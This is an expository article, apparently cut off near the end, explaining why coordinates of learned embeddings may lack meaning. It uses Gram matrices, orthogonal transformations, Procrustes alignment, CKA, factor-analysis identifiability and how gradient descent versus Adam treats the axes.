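# Why a learned embedding's coordinates may have no meaning: Gram matrices, rotation and privileged axes

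## Embeddings, coordinates and neurons

A neural network converts an input, such as a word, a photograph or a patch of satellite data, into lists of numbers, and does all its further computation on those lists. Each list is an embedding, or representation, of the input at that point in the computation, and each number in it is a coordinate. People who study trained networks often check the coordinates one by one for a value that tracks a recognisable property. They might find that coordinate 17 is high for animals and low for everything else. This pattern may reveal something about the network, or it may only reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

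Two surveyors can map the same country with grids turned at different angles. They will agree on the distance between any two towns but give nearly every town different coordinates. An embedding likewise places each input as a point in a space, usually one with hundreds or thousands of axes. If training depends on those points only through their Gram matrix, the table of dot products between them, then it fixes the points only up to rotation and reflection, and coordinate 17 is measured along one of many equally valid axes. Whether training meets this condition can differ between networks and between places inside one network.

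Some researchers label single coordinates. *NeurEO* (2026) examines how individual coordinates of Earth-observation embeddings vary with land cover and elevation, and arrives at labels as specific as "North vs South woodland edge". But according to a proposition in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026), the numerical coordinates of learned embeddings are not unique, which limits how far they can be interpreted. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives an example of two networks that separate "dog" from "cat" by the same angle and distance but assign the two concepts completely different coordinates.

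Researchers still dispute whether the coordinates of large language models' representations are arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain why the answer matters in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. If the coordinates are arbitrary, studying single units reveals no more than studying random directions would. Otherwise, methods that ignore the axes miss real structure.

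### Vectors, dot products and directions

A vector here is a list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, start with vectors made by counting how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near a given word in a large body of text. In Wikipedia, the counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information".

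To compare two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. This is the dot product:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

The dot product is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, so it can measure similarity. It also grows with the size of the numbers, so it tends to be larger for frequent words, which have bigger counts. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors corrects for this, where the length |v| is the square root of v · v. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

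Every axis of these count vectors has a meaning that somebody chose, such as "pie" for the first. Learned embeddings are much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers for a word, and the numbers can be negative. They start out random and training adjusts them, without anyone deciding what each one should represent. Jurafsky and Martin remark that these dimensions have no clear interpretation.

An axis is the line along which one coordinate changes while all the others stay fixed. A direction is any vector of length 1, whether or not it lies along an axis. The dot product v · u gives how far a vector v extends in a direction u. For most directions, it combines many coordinates of v, but if u has a 1 in seventeenth place and 0 everywhere else, it is just coordinate 17.

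A made-up example with two coordinates shows how the distinction matters. The left column of numbers gives the embeddings of three words, and the right column gives the same points rotated clockwise about the origin by about 74 degrees.

| Word | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 0) | (1.4, −4.8) |
| cat | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| truck | (−3, 4) | (3, 4) |

Before the turn, the first coordinate looks like an animal detector, with 5 for the dog, 4 for the cat and −3 for the truck. After the turn, it no longer separates the animals from the truck, which scores 3, between the dog's 1.4 and the cat's 4. The dot product of dog and cat is 20 in both columns, and the other dot products are also unchanged. The animal property is still present as a direction, though it is no longer the first coordinate. The direction (1, 0) has turned with the points and become (0.28, −0.96),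 and their dot products with it are still 5, 4 and −3. With only two axes, the second coordinate now shows most of the contrast, with its sign reversed. In a space with hundreds of axes, a random turn would usually spread the contrast over nearly all of them, leaving only a little on each.

A rotation turns the whole cloud of points around the origin. A reflection replaces the cloud with its mirror image; the simplest reflection flips the sign of one coordinate. Neither changes any length, any angle or the distance between any two points. Mathematicians use the term "orthogonal transformation" for rotations, reflections and combinations of the two, though discussions of neural networks often use "rotation" for them all. Some comparisons between networks deliberately ignore such changes. For example, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) analyzes geometry by the relative arrangement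 of points, so it treats two embeddings that differ by a rotation as the same.

### Inside a layer and a transformer block

The basic layer of a neural network takes a vector x and computes

h = f(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix, a table of learned numbers in which each row has as many entries as x. Multiplying by W takes the dot product of x with every row, so each resulting number measures how well x matches one learned pattern. The vector b adds a constant to each number. The activation function f then acts elementwise, meaning that it changes each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (1.4, −4.8) becomes (1.4, 0). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix.

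Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use it only for the output of an elementwise nonlinear function and call any other value a "unit" or "dimension", but de Varda and colleagues use it for any coordinate. The narrower sense is safer for discussing whether coordinates mean anything, because it covers only values that have been through an operation that acts on each coordinate separately, and many coordinates have not.

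A transformer, the design behind today's language models, contains both sorts. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one in a table. This vector is the token embedding, and in the original transformer of 2017 it had 512 coordinates. Some models add a vector for the token's position. The result passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each block adds two vectors to it, one from an attention layer and one from a small network called a feedforward layer or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds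 its result back through another.

Attention is the only part of the block that brings in information from other tokens. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, each attention head (the original transformer had eight per layer) multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, then divides by the square root of the key's dimension to keep the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, and a final matrix maps the combined output of all the heads back to the width of the stream. Softmax is nonlinear, but it acts on the scores, one for each token, not on the coordinates of an embedding.

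The MLP works on each token separately:

MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), f acts on each of the resulting numbers, and W₂ projects the result back to the original size. A fourfold expansion is typical. Ferrando and colleagues note that the output can be written as a sum over neurons, each contributing a fixed vector (a column of W₂) multiplied by the neuron's current value. Every MLP neuron therefore has two vectors in the space of the residual stream: the row of W₁ that determines when it is active, and the column of W₂ that it adds when active. Newer models differ in the details. The Llama 3 models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies each number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with z. They then multiply the result, coordinate by coordinate, by a second projection of the same input.

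The vectors in a block therefore differ in the one respect that matters most for the meaning of axes:

| Vector | Coordinates in the original transformer | Has it just passed through an elementwise activation function? |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 512 | No |
| Residual stream | 512 | No |
| Queries, keys and values | 64 each per head | No |
| Attention output | 512 | No |
| MLP activations, between W₁ and W₂ | 2,048 | Yes |
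| MLP output, after W₂ | 512 | No |

Layer normalisation, which precedes both the attention layer and the MLP in most current models, doesn't fit neatly into this division. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor and adds a learned offset. (Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction.) The learned factors apply along the axes, even though layer normalisation is not an activation function.

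### What researchers read from neurons and from directions

Researchers hope to find features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is plural" or "contains a dog's snout". It is hard to define the term more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature would admit mixtures such as "cat plus car", while accepting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relied on before chemists knew of it. They lean towards defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular.

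Some researchers look for features in single neurons. They pick a property, run many inputs through the network and search for neurons whose values vary with it. De Varda and colleagues cite searches for punctuation, grammatical number, sentiment, particular programming languages and individual facts. To test whether the network uses a neuron, researchers ablate it by fixing its value at zero or at its average, then check how the output changes.

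The same intervention works on whole groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a Llama model the openings "The parents" and "The parent" and estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the choice between "are" and "is". They keep the neurons with the highest estimates and hold all the others at their averages. If the model still chooses the right verb, the neurons they kept are enough for the task. Studying neurons also requires no further training. That is one reason *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) uses them for robot-control models, since open robotics datasets are small and the main alternative needs a great deal of data.

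The other tradition works with directions and does not assume that the axes matter. The simplest method is subtraction. The vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" gives a direction for gender, and adding it to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's vectors. If the probe is linear, its weights are a direction. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. Sparse autoencoders need a lot of data, but they find directions without a property chosen in advance. They are auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, usually far more than the space has dimensions, and rewrite each vector as a sum of a few of them.

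Much of the support for working with directions comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A leading explanation for them is superposition: the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold five features if their directions point at the corners of a regular pentagon. These features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features are then rarely active together. Superposition is easier still in high-dimensional spaces, which have far more nearly perpendicular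 directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

A polysemantic coordinate responds to many unrelated things. De Varda and colleagues reject the inference that it therefore has no meaning, and they seem right to. Such a coordinate may still follow one of those things more closely than a random mixture of all the coordinates would. Superposition also doesn't depend on the axes. It can occur in a word embedding, where no activation function privileges any axis, as well as among the neurons of an MLP. Testing whether coordinate 17 is special requires comparing the network's native basis, the axes in which the computer stores the numbers, with rotated axes.

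## What a Gram matrix determines and what it leaves free

Suppose a network encodes n inputs as vectors v₁, …, vₙ, each with d coordinates. Let V be the d × n matrix whose columns are these vectors. The Gram matrix is G = VᵀV, where Vᵀ is the transpose of V, with its rows and columns swapped. G is n × n, and its entry in row i and column j is the dot product vᵢ · vⱼ, so its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the vectors.

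A second set of vectors w₁, …, wₙ in the same d-dimensional space has the same Gram matrix as v₁, …, vₙ exactly when there is an orthogonal transformation Q such that wᵢ = Qvᵢ for every i. MathWorld's *Gram Matrix* states that the matrix determines the vectors "up to an orthogonal transformation".

Rotations preserve every dot product, so nobody can recover the original axes from the table of dot products. Nothing else preserves them all, so stretching the cloud of points, bending it, or moving one point on its own would change the table.

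### The proof

The easy direction takes one line. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. For any two vectors u and v,

(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv = u · v

For the harder direction, only the agreement of the two tables is given, and Q has to be built from it. The idea is to send each combination of the v's to the same combination of the w's:

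T(c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ) = c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ

There is a possible snag. Several different combinations of the v's may add up to the same vector, and T would make no sense if they led to different places. The Gram matrix prevents this, because it fixes the length of every combination:

|c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ|² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) = |c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ|²

If coefficients c and c′ produce the same vector, then the combination with coefficients c − c′ has length 0. By the equation, the matching combination of the w's also has length 0, so it is the zero vector. This means c and c′ also give the same combination of the w's. T is therefore well defined, and the same equation shows that it preserves length. It also preserves dot products, because the identity 2u · v = |u|² + |v|² − |u − v|² expresses them in terms of lengths. The textbook chapter *Basics of Euclidean Geometry* uses this identity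 for the same purpose.

T acts only on the span of the v's, which is the set of all their linear combinations. If the span is the whole space, T is the Q that the theorem requires. Otherwise the span has dimension k < d. T sends only the zero vector to zero, so the w's also span k dimensions, and each set leaves d − k dimensions perpendicular to it. To extend T to Q, we choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each leftover space and map those in the first space one to one onto those in the second. Any vector x is the sum of a part s in the span of the v's and a part t perpendicular to it. Q moves s by T and t by the new rule. The two results are still perpendicular, so Pythagoras gives |Qx|² = |s|² + |t|² = |x|². Q preserves every length, so it is orthogonal. *Remarks on the interpolation method* (2020) completes the map in the same way.

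*Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) takes a shortcut that works when the vectors span the space. It chooses d of the v's that form a basis and finds the Q that carries them to their partners. Every remaining wⱼ has the same dot products with those partners as Qvⱼ does. Since the partners also form a basis, and a vector is determined by its dot products with a basis, wⱼ = Qvⱼ.

### Three vectors in the plane

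Take a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), and turn them anticlockwise by 45 degrees.

| Vector | Before | After | Dot product with a | With b | With c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last three columns are the Gram matrix, which is the same for both versions. As with the dog, the cat and the truck, the turn changes what coordinate 1 seems to mean. Before the turn, it groups a with c. Afterwards, it has opposite signs for a and b and is zero for c.

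The example also shows how much the table does settle. Here c = a + b, and this can be worked out without any coordinates:

|a + b − c|² = 1 + 1 + 2 + 2(0) − 2(1) − 2(1) = 0

In any other set of vectors with this Gram matrix, the third must again be the sum of the other two.

### Counting the freedom

If the v's span the space, only one Q maps them to a given set of w's, because where a linear map sends a spanning set determines the whole map. The rank of the Gram matrix equals the dimension of the span, so you can check this condition from the Gram matrix alone. If the span is smaller, Q can rotate or reflect the remaining dimensions in any way without changing where the v's go. For example, if c = (1, 1) is the only vector, both the 45-degree rotation and a reflection send it to (0, 1.41).

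This kind of uniqueness concerns two sets that are already given. Someone who has only the Gram matrix can apply any Q they like and get another set that fits it, and there are a great many to choose from. A d × d matrix has d² entries. For it to be orthogonal, its d columns must have length 1, which is d conditions, and each pair of them must be perpendicular, which is another d(d − 1)/2. That leaves d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. In the plane there is one, the angle of the turn. At the original transformer's width of 512 there are 130,816, and at a width of 4,096 there are 8,386,560, or about 8.4 million. Reflections double the set of possibilities but add no further parameters. (Where the vectors span only k dimensions, turns of the leftover space change nothing, so (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 of the parameters drop out.)

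An embedding table for 100,000 tokens at a width of 4,096 holds about 410 million numbers. The dot products fix about 98 per cent of the table's degrees of freedom, but varying the remaining 8.4 million can change every number in it.

### What survives a rotation

Dot products determine lengths, angles and distances, so all three are the same in any two embeddings with the same Gram matrix. Each input therefore has the same nearest neighbours in both, and any clustering method based on ordinary distance finds the same clusters.

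Conversely, distances determine the dot products once one of the points is chosen as the origin. In MathWorld's formula, if rᵢ is the distance of point i from the origin and dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, their dot product is (rᵢ² + rⱼ² − dᵢⱼ²)/2. A table of distances therefore leaves the same freedom as a Gram matrix, plus the freedom to shift all the points together.

A linear readout also works equally well on the turned points, because its direction can turn with them, as the animal direction did in the earlier example. If a probe has weights r, the probe Qr makes the same predictions on the turned points, because (Qr) · (Qx) = r · x. A penalty on the squared length of the weights, which is common in training probes, is also the same for r and Qr, but a penalty on the sum of their absolute values can change because that sum depends on the axes.

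Neuroscientists have had a similar discussion about brains. They describe a single neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its average response varies with a property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the tuning curves determine the distances between response patterns, but that many different sets of tuning curves give the same distances. In one of their examples, a population of neurons has evenly spaced, bell-shaped curves for orientation. Shifting and rotating the response patterns gives quite different curves but leaves the distances unchanged. If the noise in the responses is equally strong in all directions and doesn't depend on the stimulus, the distances determine how well an observer could tell any two stimuli apart. But they don't show whether a few selective neurons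 carry a distinction or many neurons share it.

The things that a rotation destroys are those that people look for when they read coordinates one at a time:

- **The values of a coordinate.** Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The exceptions are rotations that only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. These merely relabel the axes, so that coordinate 17 might become coordinate 42 with its pattern of values intact.
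- **Sparsity.** A vector of 4,096 coordinates with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere can turn into one with 1/64 in every position. Its length is still 1.
- **Sign patterns.** The vectors a, b and c have no negative coordinates before the turn, but b has one afterwards. A requirement that every coordinate be non-negative would rule this turn out.

The rotation also changes the city-block distance between a and b, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. It falls from 2 to 1.41.

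### Dot products between inputs and between coordinates

The Gram matrix VᵀV, which compares inputs, is easy to confuse with VVᵀ, which compares coordinates. VVᵀ is d × d, and each entry shows how much two coordinates rise and fall together across all the inputs. If each coordinate's average is first subtracted from its values, VVᵀ divided by n − 1 is the covariance matrix.

Replacing V by QV leaves the first table, VᵀV, unchanged, since (QV)ᵀQV = VᵀV, but changes the second, VVᵀ, to QVVᵀQᵀ. In the example, coordinate 1 takes the values 1, 0 and 1 before the rotation and coordinate 2 takes 0, 1 and 1, which gives a correlation of −0.5. After the rotation, the correlation is 0. So a finding that two coordinates of an embedding are correlated, or that they are independent, may reflect only the choice of axes. Only some summaries of the covariance matrix, such as the total variance and the eigenvalues,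 do not depend on that choice.

Papers use "Gram matrix" for different tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a third table, which holds the dot products between the directions that encode features. Rotation doesn't change this table or the table for inputs.

### Recovering coordinates from the table

Given a Gram matrix, a computer can always produce vectors that fit it, and this can make it seem as if the table had determined the axes after all. The usual method is an eigendecomposition. It writes G as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors (the eigenvectors) and Λ is a diagonal matrix of numbers that are never negative (the eigenvalues). Taking V = Λ^½Uᵀ gives

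VᵀV = UΛ^½Λ^½Uᵀ = UΛUᵀ = G

Rows of V with an eigenvalue of 0 contain only zeros and can go.

For the three vectors above, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0, and the method returns a = (0.71, 0.71), b = (0.71, −0.71) and c = (1.41, 0). These are the vectors from after the turn with their coordinates swapped. The Cholesky factorisation, another standard method, puts the first vector along the first axis, the second in the plane of the first two axes, and so on. It returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vectors from before the turn. Both answers are correct, and each follows from a convention. The Cholesky result depends on the order of the inputs. The eigendecomposition makes the coordinates uncorrelated (without centring) and sorts them by size, which is closely related to choosing principal components as axes.

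Even with this convention, the eigendecomposition leaves some choices open. The sign of each eigenvector can be flipped. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in their shared plane can serve as the eigenvectors. With a and b alone, G is the identity matrix, both eigenvalues are 1, and the method can return a and b rotated together by any angle. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause trouble in practice, because a small change in the data can rotate the axes a lot.

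### Fitting a rotation between two embeddings

Two separately trained networks rarely have exactly equal Gram matrices, so the practical problem is to find the rotation that brings one network's vectors closest to the other's. Let the columns of X and Y be the two networks' vectors for the same inputs. Orthogonal Procrustes fitting finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖QX − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between each rotated vector Qxᵢ and its partner yᵢ.

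When the squares are multiplied out, Q affects only one term, the sum of the dot products (Qxᵢ) · yᵢ, which should be as large as possible. Schönemann's 1966 solution uses the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁, σ₂, …. The sum then equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = AᵀQB. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which gives Q = ABᵀ.

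Researchers first used such maps widely to match word embeddings across languages. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, the early version from 2013 fitted an unrestricted linear map to a small dictionary of translations, and a 2015 refinement required the map to be orthogonal. The method needs paired inputs, or a way to guess the pairs. It also needs the same number of coordinates on both sides, which can be achieved by padding the shorter vectors with zeros.

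*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the error left after fitting when the Gram matrices are only roughly equal. If the root-mean-square difference between corresponding dot products is at most δ, then the average squared distance between partners after fitting is at most √(2d) × δ, where d is the number of coordinates. For vectors of length 1 with 512 coordinates and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.32, so the average cosine is at least 0.84. No bound of this form can be tighter, because Maystre and colleagues also constructed a case that reaches it. For real embeddings, the distances were well below the bound across all 21 pairings of seven text-embedding models.

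Maystre and colleagues also tested retrieval with the same seven models. They encoded a collection of documents with one model and the search queries with another, then ranked the documents by dot product. Retrieval between different models failed almost completely with the raw vectors, but became workable after they fitted the orthogonal map Q on 10,000 documents. The cases of practical interest are those where the query model is the stronger of the two. In most of these, an orthogonal map also beat an unrestricted linear one, even though the unrestricted map always fits the sample at least as closely. This is probably because the unrestricted map distorts the stronger model's geometry to get the closer fit.

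Something similar holds for models that place images and captions in a shared space. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared independently trained models, including OpenAI's CLIP and a version of CLIP trained on a different dataset. Two models' vectors for the same image had a cosine near 0. After subtracting the averages and fitting one orthogonal map, they got cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9. They fitted the map on images alone, yet it also brought the two models' text vectors much closer together. This is strong evidence that such models differ mostly in their axes, though a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for real differences.

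Their theory also covers the case where part of the Gram matrix is missing. Suppose two models agree on the dot products between images and texts, but the dot products between different images are unknown. Multiplying the image vectors by an invertible matrix M and the text vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every image–text dot product unchanged, so these products fix the vectors only up to an invertible linear map. But these models also scale every vector to length 1, and Gupta and colleagues proved that this forces the map to be orthogonal if the images are varied enough.

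A fitted Q can also show whether two networks use similar axes. The closer Q is to a reordering of coordinates, the more similar the axes are. Some of the text models in the Maystre study were trained so that the leading coordinates hold most of the information and users can shorten the vectors by dropping later coordinates. Between two such models, Q typically matched the first 16 to 32 coordinates of one with the leading coordinates of the other. Because this training treats the coordinates differently, the freedom the theorem describes no longer fully applies.

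### Similarity measures that ignore the axes

Often researchers want only a score for how alike two representations are. Two popular scores work from tables of pairwise comparisons. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, makes a table of the similarities (or distances) between all pairs of inputs for each network, then calculates the correlation between the two tables. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, was brought to neural networks by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In its linear form, it subtracts each coordinate's average, computes the Gram matrices K = XᵀX and L = YᵀY, and takes the cosine between them as if each were one long vector:

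CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind.

Since X enters the formula only through its Gram matrix, rotating X cannot change the score. The vectors a, b and c get a perfect CKA of 1 with their rotated versions, although coordinate 1 has a different pattern in each. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator also equals ‖YXᵀ‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every coordinate of one network and every coordinate of the other. Although it is computed from individual coordinates, this sum does not depend on the choice of axes. It equals the sum of the squared singular values of YXᵀ, the matrix used in Procrustes fitting, and rotating either network does not change those singular values.

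Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations but not every invertible linear map. A measure that ignores all such maps gives every full-rank representation the same score once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs.

A high CKA is thus no evidence that two networks share axes, nor is a low one evidence that they encode different features. Liu and colleagues studied networks in superposition, which encode n features in a smaller number of dimensions, m. When m is much smaller than n, both scores are about m/n for two networks that encode the same features along independently chosen random directions. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the scores are around 0.1 even though the features are the same.

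To compare axes, a measure has to allow fewer transformations than the Procrustes distance does. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes a measure that works like the Procrustes distance but allows only reorderings of the coordinates. The paper extends it to networks of different sizes by letting one neuron partially match several others. For a, b and c and their rotated versions, the Procrustes distance is 0, while the best reordering gives a distance of about 1.53.

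## When training cannot single out the axes

The freedom to rotate an embedding matters only if training does not determine the rotation. By 1950, statisticians could pose such questions precisely for models in which hidden quantities, such as a person's mental abilities, influence the data only indirectly. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, asked what one could learn from an unlimited amount of such data.

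They use "structure" to mean a complete account of how the observations arise, consisting of a probability distribution for the hidden variables and the equations that link them to the observed ones. A model is the set of structures the investigator considers possible. Two structures are equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution of observations. A parameter of the true structure is identifiable if it has the same value in every equivalent structure in the model. If it doesn't, more data cannot determine its value, because several values would remain possible even if the distribution of observations were known exactly.

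### The factors behind test scores

One of their examples is factor analysis, in the form that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it. It explains people's scores on a battery of tests by a few underlying abilities, or factors. A person's scores are

y = Λz + v

Here z holds the person's level on each factor. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and v holds whatever is peculiar to each test, including error. Suppose that the factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other and with v. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

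ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix containing the variances of v. All the variables are Gaussian with mean 0, so this matrix contains everything the scores can reveal. But (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ for any orthogonal Q, so rotated loadings fit the scores exactly as well. ΛΛᵀ is the Gram matrix of the tests' loadings, and it leaves the usual freedom.

Suppose there are six tests, three verbal and three numerical:

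| Tests | Loadings | The same loadings after an orthogonal transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.71, 0.42) |
| Each numerical test | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.71, −0.42) |

The middle column describes a verbal ability and a numerical ability. The right column describes a general ability that helps equally with all six tests, plus a tendency to be better with words than with numbers. Both pairs of factors give a covariance of 0.68 between two tests of the same kind and 0.32 between a verbal and a numerical test, so we could not tell which pair was real even with scores from a million people.

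Koopmans and Reiersøl also let the factors be correlated in any way, so the loadings are determined only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. The number of factors is still identifiable, and Ψ generally is too if there are few enough factors (fewer than three for six tests). To identify the loadings, Thurstone assumed that each factor plays no part in some of the tests, so its column of Λ contains zeros. With enough zeros, suitably arranged, the loadings are identifiable even if nobody knows in advance where the zeros are. Koopmans and Reiersøl insist that such assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, not from a wish for a unique answer. Later methods such as varimax pick a rotation by a numerical criterion.

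### The argument against reading coordinates

For neural networks, the case against reading coordinates one at a time runs as follows:

1. The training loss depends on the representation only through dot products, either among its own vectors or with the weights that read it.
2. So every rotation of a solution is an equally good solution.
3. The starting weights and the optimiser favour no axis.
4. So the axes of the trained representation are a random draw from all the possible ones.
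5. So a coordinate means no more than a random direction.

Statements 1 and 3 are the only assumptions about the network. Statement 2 follows from 1 because rotations preserve dot products and the weights that read the representation can rotate with it.

The argument needs 3 because the random draw doesn't follow from the equal losses. The loss doesn't determine which of the equally good solutions training will reach. Suppose the whole network is one vector w = (w₁, w₂) and the loss is (|w|² − 1)². Every point on the circle of radius 1 has a loss of zero. With small steps, gradient descent moves w along the straight line through the origin and its starting point, and stops at the circle. If w always starts on the first axis, training always ends at (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Only the first coordinate is then nonzero in every run, although the loss depends only on the length of w.

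Statement 5 is about many training runs. If training is equally likely to produce a set of vectors or the same set rotated by Q, for every Q, then coordinate 17 has the same probability distribution as the dot product with any other fixed unit vector. In a single run, coordinate 17 may still track some property fairly well, just as a random direction may. Its typical cosine with any given feature direction is about 1/√d, or 1/64 at a width of 4,096. A label for that coordinate could be accurate for one network, but there would be no reason to expect it to hold after retraining.

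### Why gradient descent favours no axis

Let W be the weights that produce the representation, so that replacing W by QW rotates it. Assume that the training loss L satisfies L(QW) = L(W) for every orthogonal Q. If other weights read the representation, they must be rotated to match, and the same reasoning applies.

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient ∇L(W), the table of how fast the loss rises with each weight. Adding a small change E to W must alter the loss as much as adding QE to QW. If ⟨A, B⟩ stands for the sum of the products of matching entries, this says

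⟨∇L(QW), QE⟩ = ⟨∇L(W), E⟩

The left side equals ⟨Qᵀ∇L(QW), E⟩. As the equation holds for every E, Qᵀ∇L(QW) = ∇L(W), and so ∇L(QW) = Q∇L(W). The gradient turns with the weights. One step from the rotated weights gives

QW − η∇L(QW) = Q(W − η∇L(W))

which is the rotated version of one step from the original weights. Two runs that start at W₀ and QW₀ therefore differ by exactly Q after the first step, and by the same reasoning after every later step.

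The randomness comes from the starting weights. If they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and equal variance, the probability density of W₀ depends only on the sum of its squared entries. Q preserves that sum, so QW₀ is as likely a starting point as W₀. After T steps, QW_T is therefore as likely an outcome as W_T, which is statement 4.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) applies the same induction to rotations of the input data instead, and lists which training choices preserve the symmetry. Momentum does, and so does a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The optimiser Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, preserves symmetry only under reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, as does a penalty on the weights' absolute values. Starting weights that are independent but not Gaussian can also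 single out the axes. For example, uniformly distributed weights fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than along its axes.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the symmetry directly on small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Singh made twin networks whose starting weights differed by random rotations inside the attention heads, chosen so that the twins computed exactly the same function, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Under stochastic gradient descent, the twins stayed as close together as two unrotated copies whose starting weights differed by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. Rounding errors can explain a gap that small. When Singh trained the twins with Adam instead, they separated at the first step.

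### A toy model in which only WᵀW matters

The toy model with which Elhage and colleagues studied superposition meets the first assumption exactly. Its input x is a list of n features. Each is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter vector h with m coordinates, then tries to rebuild x from it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. Column i of W is the direction that encodes feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j measures how strongly feature j leaks into the reconstruction of feature i.

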